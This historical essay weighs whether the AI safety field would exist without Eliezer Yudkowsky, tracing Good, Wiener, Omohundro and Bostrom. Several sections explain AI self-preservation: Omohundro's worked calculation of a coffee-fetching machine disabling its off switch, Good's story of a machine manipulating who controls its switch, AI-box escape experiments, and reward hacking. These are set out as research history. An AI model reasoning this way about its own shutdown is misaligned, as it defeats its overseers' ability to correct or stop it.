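# Would AI safety have arisen without Eliezer Yudkowsky?

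## What Yudkowsky did, and how to imagine history without him

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe, including human extinction. Its researchers work at universities, nonprofit institutes, government bodies and the companies that build the most capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and researcher born in 1979, co-founded the field's oldest institute in 2000, and many people call him the field's founder. Whether the field would exist if he had spent his life on something else is a counterfactual question, meaning a question about what would have happened if some past fact had been different.

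People disagree about whether AI safety would have arisen without Yudkowsky partly because they count different things as AI safety. Warnings about intelligent machines are much older than Yudkowsky. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists about two dozen stories, papers and books from before the institute's founding, from a seventeenth-century golem legend to an article by the computer scientist Bill Joy in *Wired* in April 2000. Anyone who counts warnings will say that AI safety existed before Yudkowsky wrote about it. A field also requires people who are paid to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI and who share problems, institutions and funding. No such field existed in 1999, and people still dispute who else would have built it.

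Historians and participants also divide the credit differently. Yudkowsky's organisation, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, claims to have been the first to work on the alignment of superintelligent AI as a technical problem. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) gives the leading part in the 2000s to Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. The two had been debating since 1998, so Bostrom's books don't reliably show what he would have written without Yudkowsky. It is also hard to tell what almost everyone who joined the field later would have done without him, since most of them had read one or the other.

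Three terms recur throughout. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as survival and resources.

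Yudkowsky put both claims, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, to the economist Bryan Caplan and asked which one he denied. In the version that Caplan (2016) reprinted, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips does not hate anyone, but people are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Caplan readily agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge. Several people developed these ideas. Burden et al. credit Bostrom with proposing the orthogonality thesis, and trace instrumental convergence to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose account of AI "drives" Bostrom later expanded.

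### From speeding AI up to making it safe

In 1997, as a teenager, Yudkowsky still believed that people should build superintelligence as fast as they could. He later reconstructed his argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer one action to another, and one should act as if life has a meaning. Humans have argued over what the meaning is without settling it, so they should build a mind clever enough to find out. On this view, anyone who objected that the mind might wipe out humanity was claiming either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right, and in the latter case had no ground for objecting.

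The argument holds only if any mind that works out what is right will feel compelled to do it, a premise the young Yudkowsky never stated. The orthogonality thesis contradicts that premise.

On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. (The "singularity" was the point at which machines smarter than people would make progress too fast for people to follow.) According to MIRI's history page, the original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax filings gave its purpose from 2000 to 2006 as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two descriptions are compatible if Yudkowsky at first saw Friendliness, his word for a benevolent disposition towards humanity, as a feature of the machine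 he meant to build rather than a reason to delay building it.

His doubts began in 2000 when, as he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he wondered whether some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Such people would have a motive to oppose his project, and one of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was paying for it. Yudkowsky felt he owed his benefactor honesty about what the money was buying. So he set out to specify a fallback morality for the machine, in case superintelligences did not arrive at good motives through pure logic. He thought this was a minor patch, but it was the first time he had tried to work out how to write a morality into a computer, and the details kept getting harder.

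About two years later, Yudkowsky came to see the patch as the whole problem. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he writes that in late 2002 he saw what his 1997 proposals would really have done, and decided that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to build a safe machine. MIRI places its turn to alignment between 2000 and 2003, and Burden et al. find the exact date unclear.

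Yudkowsky thought about little else for five years before he reached the position he is known for, which suggests that the position was far from obvious. But he also had an elaborate argument to unlearn and a project to defend, and a newcomer with neither might have reached the same position sooner.

### Essays, a community and some introductions

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long design document, in June 2001, before his conversion was complete. In 2002 he ran two "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. Both gatekeepers let it out, as did a third in 2005. He also proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the idea that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Burden et al. read it as a design philosophy that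 leaves many questions open, including how much agreement among people it would require.

Yudkowsky reached his largest audience through a long series of essays on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. He published them on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. LessWrong, the forum on rationality and AI that opened in 2009, grew out of those essays. Over the same years his institute co-founded and organised the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on topics from AI to regenerative medicine. From 2013 the institute also held workshops that brought in people from other disciplines to work on the mathematics of alignment.

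He also introduced people to one another. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits him with shaping the early AI investments of Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor who helped fund the Singularity Institute, and with helping connect Thiel to DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. Thiel invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind. How much the introduction mattered is open to doubt, since Hassabis was determined and might have found another way to reach Thiel. According to a *New York Times* account reported by Business Insider, he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and won him over at a party with a remark about bishops and knights.

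By 2020 MIRI's leaders had grown pessimistic about their own research and everyone else's. After ChatGPT brought AI to public attention, they turned to addressing the public and governments. In 1997 Yudkowsky had wanted to hurry superintelligence along, but in September 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem.

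### The "null string"

Yudkowsky's own view of what would have happened without him is bleak. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he wrote that he had figured these things out "using the null string as input". A null string is a programming term for text with no characters, and he meant that nobody had to argue him into seeing the problem. He found it hard to hope for much from researchers who had waited for somebody to persuade them. Later in the list, he added that twenty-one years after he began, nobody else had written such a document, and humanity still had only one person who could.

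One reader objected that Yudkowsky must have drawn on conversations and on evidence, such as the evolution of human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the null string *socially*. He said that he had of course looked at the world, but hadn't needed anyone to nag him into it.

In that narrower form, Yudkowsky's claim about himself mostly holds. He arrived at the doubt about his project himself. He says the thought of Brian Atkins helped sustain that doubt in 2000, but Atkins did not argue him into anything. The ideas Yudkowsky was working with came from others. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay had brought talk of a singularity to a wide public, and it already mentioned the possible extinction of the human race.

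Yudkowsky's claim that nobody else could have written the list is much harder to assess, because he had already published the argument at great length. Few people interested in the subject can now reach it independently, and those who might have written it themselves have less reason to. Nobody else had produced the list by 2022, but that is weak evidence that nobody else could have. *AGI Ruin* also lists specific obstacles, such as why a system might hide its intentions from those inspecting it and why a correction that works in training could fail outside it. A field can begin with much less, as long as some people think the danger serious enough to work on and find somebody to pay them.

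### Three versions of his absence

"Without Yudkowsky" can mean several things, and the answer depends on which.

In the most complete version of the counterfactual, Yudkowsky never takes up AI. The Singularity Institute, *Creating Friendly AI*, his essays and LessWrong don't exist, and he never introduces people to each other. Everyone he persuaded either comes to AI safety some other way or never does.

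In a milder version, he still writes but founds no institute. This is more plausible than it sounds, since he found his readers on Hanson's blog. The essays might still have appeared, though he would have needed another income while he wrote them. But there would have been no institute to pay salaries, hold summits and workshops, or take donations.

One can also imagine a history with the institute but without the public community. Yudkowsky and a few colleagues write technical papers for a small circle, and the summits still happen, but no forum forms around his essays. This mainly hurts recruitment, because nobody comes to AI risk through an interest in clear thinking.

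Three hypothetical careers show why these versions give different answers. A student who changed course after reading the essays in 2010 would not have done so if Yudkowsky had never taken up AI, but would have if he had merely not founded an institute. An entrepreneur who met an investor at a Singularity Summit would not have met them there without the institute, but would have without LessWrong. A professor who became alarmed by a language model in 2023, having read neither Yudkowsky nor anyone he influenced, would have done so in every version, as long as somebody still built the model by 2023.

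From here on, "without Yudkowsky" means that he never took up AI, unless another version is named. This is the plainest reading and the hardest test for rival explanations. If a route (a person or group through whom the field could have started) needed no help from him, it would very probably have been open with some help from him too, unless his presence blocked it. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, until about 2012 AI safety was closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technology, and some academics may have kept away for that reason.

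### Changing as little as possible

Counterfactual history has a poor reputation because a writer can make it support any conclusion. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin tried to make it more rigorous by setting out six criteria for judging such arguments. Two of them matter most in Yudkowsky's case.

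One is the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to start from a change that disturbs as few well-established facts as possible. It rules out asking what Napoleon would have done with missiles. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki 2020), a commentary on the six criteria, defends the rule as good method but not as universal, since even a far-fetched change can reveal a cause. The further a scenario departs from the record, the fewer real cases there are to compare it with. In Yudkowsky's case the change can be tiny. Around 1996, as a teenager fond of science fiction, he becomes absorbed in some other subject. I. J. Good has still written about an intelligence explosion, Vinge's essay still circulates, and computers keep getting faster.

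The answer depends on how one removes Yudkowsky from history. Virmajoki gives the example of asking whether he would have eaten bread for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen. He would have if the children had finished the oatmeal, but if he had failed to go shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Likewise, one could remove Yudkowsky by supposing that the transhumanist circles of the 1990s never formed, but that would also remove much of Bostrom's early company, and we would learn little about Yudkowsky. The change should affect him and leave his surroundings alone.

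The other criterion, which Tetlock and Belkin call cotenability, is that the assumptions linking the change to its result must be consistent with each other and with the change. They give the example of the economic historian Robert Fogel, who argued that the American economy of the nineteenth century would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that one cannot support this by assuming that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine decades sooner, because a theory of invention that implies cars fifty years early should also imply railways.

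It is easy to make a similar mistake about AI safety. Anyone who argues that another founder would soon have come forward because the idea was ripe by 2000 has to explain why nobody founded an institute in the thirty-five years after Good's paper. The reason may be that computers were slow and few people expected human-level AI in their lifetimes, but then they also have to explain when those obstacles would have gone away, and for whom.

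Virmajoki thinks Elster's point can be pushed too far. We don't need a theory that explains Yudkowsky's absence to ask what would have happened without him. Suppose a colony of bacteria doubles every hour and now numbers 4,000. Had it numbered 8,000, it would clearly have reached 16,000 an hour later, even though its growth rate made 8,000 impossible at that moment. In the same way, we can change one fact about history and assume that the ordinary regularities still hold.

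If Hagey is right about Thiel and DeepMind, then removing Yudkowsky may also remove some of DeepMind's early money, and with it some of the progress that later alarmed people who had never read him. He affected the field directly, by persuading people, and indirectly, by helping the companies whose products made the danger look real. Virmajoki allows an intermediate cause like DeepMind to be either held fixed or left free to change, as long as the writer says which. Leaving it free is better here, because holding DeepMind and its successors exactly as they were would keep some of Yudkowsky's effects in a history that is supposed to exclude him.

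### What to ask of each candidate

Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed to find that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Yudkowsky's admirers will notice everyone who read him, and his critics will notice everyone who did not. Asking the same questions about every candidate gives some protection against this.

*Did the person hold the view before exposure?* Exposure means contact with Yudkowsky's writing, or with people he had persuaded, before someone took up AI risk. The best evidence is a dated text from before the contact. Memoirs, including Yudkowsky's, are weaker evidence because, as he concedes, memory is reconstructed each time we recall something. The legal scholar Richard Posner is a useful example. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he discussed at some length the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, and a 2013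 MIRI blog post described his analysis as apparently independent of both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. This is believable partly because Posner worried that machines might become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species, a risk that Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not stress.

Reading Yudkowsky does not prove that someone was persuaded by him, either. Shane Legg argued with Yudkowsky in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* two years before co-founding DeepMind. Legg had read the argument but drew a different practical conclusion from it. He objected that making AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race.

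*Could someone else have filled the role?* Belief alone was not enough, since Posner held the belief and went back to the law. Yudkowsky was an author, founder, recruiter and go-between, and a different person might have taken on each of those jobs. A replacement would have needed free time, a patron and the ability to withstand criticism. By Yudkowsky's account, people who hoped to build general AI in the early 2000s took someone seriously for having code or promising some, and anyone who admitted to not being ready to write any lost standing at once. Established researchers had more standing to lose, but they also had salaries, students and access to journals, which he lacked.

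*How long would the delay have been?* Some steps would have been delayed more than others without him, since one person can write a paper but an institute needs money and staff. Calendar years are also a crude measure of delay. Losing five years before 2012, when deep learning took off, would have left the field with much less theory about systems that nobody could yet build. The same delay after 2018 would have meant that companies were training large language models while hardly anyone studied what could go wrong. And if his absence had slowed AI itself, safety research could have started later and still had as much time before advanced AI arrived.

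Without Yudkowsky, a field called AI safety could have had different problems, methods and people. The nearest real example is machine ethics, the study of how to build moral judgement into machines. It took shape at a symposium in the autumn of 2005, and by 2008 Oxford University Press had published a book on it, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines*. Its central question was how to make an artificial moral agent, whereas Yudkowsky's was how to keep a machine far more capable than its makers from killing them. A historian who counted machine ethics as AI safety would have to conclude that the field needed Yudkowsky very little.

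## I. J. Good and Steve Omohundro: the argument without an institution

By the time Yudkowsky was born in 1979, several scientists had published the main reasons to fear machines more intelligent than people. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, traced those reasons back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine before machines came to rule them. Novelists sometimes described the dangers before scientists did. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads from computer to computer, learns to protect itself and gather resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

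### From Turing to Vinge

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them to take control. He said little about how to avoid this.

In 1959, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, wrote that a machine good enough at design could design a better machine, and that an "explosion" would then occur. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He gave this advice only a sentence, but it is recognisably the alignment problem, and he wrote it twenty years before Yudkowsky was born.

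Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed the difficulty of giving a machine the right purpose in a lecture of December 1959, which *Science* printed the following year. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it. Machines also act much faster than people. If we start one and cannot step in before it finishes, Wiener argued, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Such a machine can do harm without rebelling, by carrying out a badly chosen purpose.

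Good returned to the subject in 1965 with the paper that made the intelligence explosion famous. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. According to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, people who quote this passage almost always leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good said that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

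Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay drew heavily on Good's paper, added an argument against confining the machine. He compared it to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Yudkowsky acted out much the same idea nine years later in his AI-box experiments.

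Computer scientists with no particular interest in superintelligence could arrive at a smaller version of the problem. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington published "The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)", named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They worked on software agents that did chores on a user's computer. An agent told to free disk space might delete files its owner needed, so Weld and Etzioni proposed one constraint that forbids the agent to disturb certain things and another that lets it change them if it restores them before it finishes. They worked out how a planning program could respect both, and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

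Yudkowsky was fourteen and had nothing to do with this, so the idea that programs need safeguards against following instructions too literally would have existed without him. But people who accepted that idea did not necessarily fear catastrophe. Etzioni, for example, later became a prominent critic of the claim that superintelligent AI threatens humanity.

### An association that nobody started

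In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good repeated his view that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He argued that even if the chance of having one soon was small, the consequences would be so large that it was not too early to think about them. He proposed that people start an association to deal with the dangers, and hoped they would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

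Good also answered the most common reply to such warnings, that we could always switch off the power. A switch works only if the people in charge of it are willing to use it, and in Good's story the machine influences who those people are. It recommends hiring older men who will not worry about losing their jobs, advises paying them well, and later replaces them with robots. It encourages people to ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, gets the authorities to imprison or execute them. Good concluded that we must keep an eye on a machine's motivation, as we should with politicians. The story assumes that people already take the machine's advice on staffing and politics, so it has little bearing on a machine that nobody trusts.

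Nothing seems to have come of the association. Readers at the time were apparently more interested in what Good let slip in the paper about his secret wartime work with Turing. The earliest known article to cite the paper for its discussion of superintelligence came from the Singularity Institute's own staff in 2012, forty-two years later. One can only guess why nobody took up the proposal. It appeared among numerous other forecasts and a scheme for "press-button peace", in the first volume of a journal of environmental studies, where few computer scientists were likely to see it. Good also did not start the association himself.

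Good did not consistently put safety first either. In 1982 he wrote that one could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine and then asking it to solve philosophical problems, including those that hinder the design of an ethical machine. Yudkowsky arrived at a similar plan as a teenager in 1997. The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but thought we had very little choice but to rush towards them, because only a fast-growing civilisation could survive deadly viruses, asteroids and the eventual expansion of the sun. So people could understand the danger and still want to hurry. After Yudkowsky changed his mind, he made preventing the danger his occupation, which neither Good nor Moravec had done.

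### Why a machine would protect itself

Good assumed that his machine would try to stay switched on. Steve Omohundro, whose company was trying to build a self-improving AI, gave a reason. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives" unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He presented the paper in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. He told the audience that even a chess robot would resist being unplugged, because it could not play chess while it was off (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

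Suppose, for example, that a machine's only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee, which it values at 1, and that there is a 20% chance somebody will switch it off on the way. If it is switched off, it scores 0. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. If it first disables the switch, which takes time and effort worth 0.01, it is certain to get the coffee and scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so it disables the switch. In general, such a machine will do this whenever the chance of a shutdown, multiplied by the value of the goal, is greater than the value of the time and effort needed to prevent it, and with these figures even a 2% chance is enough.

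The argument works without a built-in fear of death, and it applies to goals that have nothing to do with coffee. Similar reasoning leads to the other drives. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) put each drive as advice to a chess player, who should try to get more resources, more copies of itself or better algorithms if they would lead to better chess, and should resist a change of goal if it would mean less chess.

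The calculation assumes that the machine chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Omohundro defended this assumption with an argument from economics. In Omohundro (2007), *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, he imagined someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off. More generally, an agent with no weaknesses of this sort must behave as if it were maximising expected utility, meaning the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. This result rests on theory developed by John von Neumann and later economists.

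Evolution removes only the weaknesses that cause trouble in practice. Omohundro recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. He argued that a self-improving machine would look for such weaknesses and repair them before they caused trouble. It would therefore come to resemble the rational agent of economics textbooks, whatever its original design.

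This is the least secure step. A machine has a reason to fix a weakness only if it would lose more by leaving the weakness than by repairing it, and only if it can rewrite itself. Burden et al. point out that people, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, do not obviously maximise any utility function. The theorem also does not restrict what the agent values. A machine could be perfectly rational by this standard and still leave its switch alone, if that was what it cared about most.

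Designers might therefore try to make being shut down worth something to the machine. If it valued being off at 0.96 instead of 0, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.992, slightly more than disabling it. But if the café may be closed, so that even an undisturbed machine has only a 90% chance of finding coffee, being off is worth more than carrying on, and the machine has a reason to provoke its owners into switching it off. Burden et al. describe a more general version of this problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues identified. The machine resists shutdown if it values it too little and tries to cause it if it values it too much. An indifferent machine has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things go very well.

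The argument can also fail for more ordinary reasons. A machine that does not know it has an off switch cannot decide to disable it. If disabling the switch reduces the machine's expected value by 0.25, perhaps because people would notice and take it apart, the machine can expect only 0.75 and does better to leave the switch alone. A more capable machine would probably face a smaller reduction, so good behaviour in a weak machine is poor evidence about a strong one. The argument also assumes that the coffee machine is certain about what it should value. Stuart Russell and his colleagues later modelled a machine that is unsure what people want, and so can have a reason to let them switch it off.

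### How much Omohundro had heard

Omohundro's argument would be strong evidence that AI safety did not need Yudkowsky if Omohundro had reached it alone. He may have, but no dated text shows it. In a 2024 interview, StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, he said that he had worked on AI for forty years and had thought it an unqualified good until about twenty years earlier, when he began to ask what would happen if the work succeeded. That dates the change to roughly 2004, four years after Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, though Omohundro was recalling it two decades later.

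Records from 2007 show that Omohundro was in close contact with the institute. He spoke at its Singularity Summit that September, where he mentioned that Yudkowsky had quoted Good. By October he was on its advisory board, and its staff interviewed him that month. In the acknowledgements of *The Basic AI Drives*, he thanks Yudkowsky, among many others, for discussing the ideas. He also thanks Carl Shulman, who later wrote about the drives for the institute. Omohundro credited Shulman with one of the exceptions to his rule that machines will protect their goals. In a conflict, a machine might gain by adding a desire for revenge to its goals and letting its opponent know.

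Shulman seems to have affected what Omohundro did as well as what he wrote. In the blog post *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, Peter (2008), an investor, reported that Omohundro said he had largely stopped trying to create intelligent software because he was worried about how to specify an AI's goals safely. Omohundro had proposed a machine whose goal was to shut itself off after a set time. Shulman pointed out that the machine would have to consider a small chance that physics is not what it appears to be, and that the value it placed on those unlikely cases could spoil the plan. According to Peter, this helped change Omohundro's mind.

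Omohundro probably could have derived the drives without Yudkowsky, since the tools came from microeconomics and any graduate student in that subject would know them. There is weaker evidence that he would have asked the question when he did, or stopped building AI because of the answer. Peter thought Omohundro's most important concerns resembled Yudkowsky's, but found Omohundro's style more organised and more likely to convince mainstream researchers. Omohundro also avoided relying on Yudkowsky's claims about how fast an AI would improve itself. A field that began with Omohundro might have won acceptance in universities more easily.

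But most of the people who first built on the paper, including Bostrom, belonged to a circle that Yudkowsky had helped to create. EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* lists Shulman's paper, which the institute published in 2010. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five predictions, including Omohundro's and those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI research. By 2018, the argument was established enough for a mathematician, Häggström, to test it from several directions in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. One was moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, which a clever enough machine might discover.

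Forty-two years passed before anyone used what Good's 1970 paper said about superintelligence, compared with about two years for Omohundro's. Omohundro's paper was more rigorous, and he put it online and took it to a conference on the subject, so the difference isn't all due to the audience. But he did have readers whose job was to think about such things, which Good did not. The wider world was still slow to notice Omohundro's work. Future of Life Institute's *Laying the foundations for ethics and safety in computing and AI* (2024) announced that he had received an award for people who have not had enough recognition.

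### Ideas or organisers?

One can read this history as a sign that the field would have arisen without Yudkowsky. Turing, Good, Wiener, Vinge and Omohundro all saw that intelligent machines might escape human control, and all but Omohundro did so before Yudkowsky founded any organization. lukeprog drew a similar conclusion, writing that the ideas had not appeared all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men". He hoped his timeline would reduce hero worship and help people judge how often someone arrives at such ideas independently.

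However, these five people were closer to having one conversation over half a century than to reaching the same idea independently. Good had worked with Turing, Vinge drew on Good, and Omohundro quoted Good at a summit that Yudkowsky's institute had organised. lukeprog also searched old texts for anticipations of ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had since named, which makes a passing remark look like an early contribution. One commenter complained that lukeprog had cherry-picked the set by leaving out the sceptics. When lukeprog asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, the commenter named nobody and replied that people do not bother to criticise an idea until someone promotes it. If that is right, hardly anyone had taken the warnings seriously enough to argue with them, which counts against the view that a field was already forming.

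In the online debate over Yudkowsky's "null string" remark, one of his defenders argued that the world was less ready for the idea than the list of precursors suggests. In a readier world, dozens of people might have worked out the danger for themselves, or researchers might have been discussing all the basic concepts by the 1960s. More of the discoverers might also have started research programmes instead of writing a science-fiction story and moving on. None of this happened. The defender added that Yudkowsky had deliberately held back many of his arguments for years to see whether anyone else would produce them.

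This argument is persuasive for the years before 2000, when nobody could have left the work to Yudkowsky and still nobody started Good's association. It is much weaker for the years since, because the people most likely to reach the same ideas independently could have read Yudkowsky first. His institute may also have deterred people from founding their own. Omohundro had the argument, the technical background and his own company, but by 2007 he could join the board of an existing institute and had less reason to start another. A long wait for the first founder also doesn't prove that only he could have done it. Another participant noted that many fields rest on insights somebody could have had much earlier, and that this doesn't make their founders the only people able to advance them.

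One researcher in the same debate gave an account that favours Yudkowsky. The researcher expected that, without him, they would be working on much the same theory of how agents behave, but perhaps to advance biology or make AI more capable. The arguments for doom had seemed obviously correct once someone pointed them out, but the researcher would not have paid attention to them otherwise. Such people mainly needed somebody to bring an old idea to their notice and suggest that they work on it.

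Organisers, then, were scarcer than ideas. Slow computers cannot fully explain why so few people came forward in Good's time, because computers were still far from human-level intelligence in 2000, when Yudkowsky found a patron and began organising. By then he also had an audience, which Good had lacked. The Extropians, a transhumanist group, had started a mailing list in 1991, and its members argued about superintelligence in hundreds of discussions. Yudkowsky did not create that audience, and Bostrom, who was also on the list, went on to build an institution too.

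## Nick Bostrom, Oxford and effective altruism

Nick Bostrom came closer than anyone else to being an alternative founder of AI safety. Born in Sweden in 1973, he studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and in 1998, while at the London School of Economics, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Good and Omohundro had no institution in which to develop their arguments, but from 2005 Bostrom had an institute at Oxford to develop his. He said that intelligent machines need not be good when Yudkowsky was still arguing that they must be, so he can hardly have learned the idea from Yudkowsky.

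### The exchange of December 1998

In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians' mailing list about whether a superintelligence would be moral. Yudkowsky, then nineteen, still believed that a superintelligence would work out what is right and do it, and that people should therefore leave moral questions to it instead of imposing their own guesses.

Bostrom disagreed. He wrote that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no threshold of intelligence above which wickedness becomes impossible. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could tell good from bad, but he thought that whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how much it cared about being good. He therefore thought the designers should build strong moral drives into the machine and tie them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

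Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the designers chose the wrong values, or if two of the machine's values conflicted. He also challenged Bostrom to define "human". A machine with too rigid a definition might keep people alive for an unimaginable number of years, forbid them to change themselves even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. He would prefer a quick death. He thought any mistake in the original design would either cancel out or grow, and he trusted it to cancel out only if the machine looked for correct answers rather than defending a fixed list. If the alternative was extermination, he put the chance that built-in constraints would save humanity at about 1%. He also thought it would be immoral to ensure that the machine was kind to people.

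The next day Bostrom (1998) divided the task into two steps. People should first define a moral system that values their survival, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. They wouldn't have to foresee every case, because a superintelligence could work out how they meant their moral terms to apply. If they got it wrong, he admitted, "possibly we're fucked", but he thought safeguards could make this less likely. One was a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic decision. Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard before it picked up speed and getting into the driver's seat. He hoped to write a paper on controlling a superintelligence over the Christmas holiday.

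Another member of the list, John Clark, objected that nobody can outwit a mind vastly more intelligent than their own. Bostrom answered that nobody would have to, if people chose the machine's values so that it did not want to hurt them. By February 1999 Yudkowsky doubted that superintelligences would have goals. Bostrom (1999) replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful behaviour, so anything that acts intelligently has goals by definition. He added that emotions are optional, and gave the example of a cold but shrewd military commander who wants only to defeat the enemy.

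Of all the candidates for Yudkowsky's role, Bostrom has the best evidence of independence, because these messages are dated and public. He addressed most of them to Yudkowsky himself, about two years before Yudkowsky's first doubts and four years before his full change of mind. Some participants in the later debate about the "null string" suspected that arguing with Bostrom had helped change Yudkowsky's mind, but in his memoirs Yudkowsky credits his worries about Brian Atkins.

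But Bostrom did not have the whole of the later view either. He saw only a slim risk that a built-in value would have monstrous consequences, while Yudkowsky insisted that nobody could predict where such a value would lead. Yudkowsky wrongly concluded that one should build in no values, but his premise is close to the reason he later gave for thinking alignment so hard. The field grew out of combining two points from their 1998 dispute. Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence does not guarantee good motives, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to specify good motives safely.

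### Bostrom's papers before and after he read Yudkowsky

Bostrom had been working on the subject before the exchange. In *Predictions from Philosophy*, which he revised until September 1998, Bostrom (1997) proposed that philosophers start a new discipline, the philosophy of superintelligence. He thought it more likely than not that someone would create a superintelligence within forty years. The discipline's questions included whether people could program such a machine in advance to be good, whether it could outwit them despite strict precautions, and whether they could use one superintelligence to control another.

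He gave the example of a machine that understands its own design and can rewire itself, and whose makers offer it pleasure as a reward for solving a problem in physics. If pleasure is its ultimate goal, it would be much easier for the machine to ignore the physics and switch the pleasure on directly, at full strength and for ever. This is an extreme case of what researchers now call reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted it to capture.

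Bostrom's remedy was to give the machine a goal in the outside world. A machine whose goal is to solve the physics problem gains nothing by making itself feel pleased or falsely believe that it has succeeded. He also suggested giving it a second value, that tampering with one's own motives is bad. The remedy is sound, but it depends on the assumption that designers know how to make a machine pursue a solution rather than some signal that usually accompanies one. Much of the later research on alignment is about that assumption.

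In this discussion Bostrom drew on Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He may have seen some of Yudkowsky's early writing by then, but he could not have found these worries about motivation there, because Yudkowsky still expected a superintelligence to find the right morality for itself. In another 1998 paper, "How Long Before Superintelligence?", Bostrom argued that faster computers and a better understanding of the brain might produce a superintelligence within a few decades.

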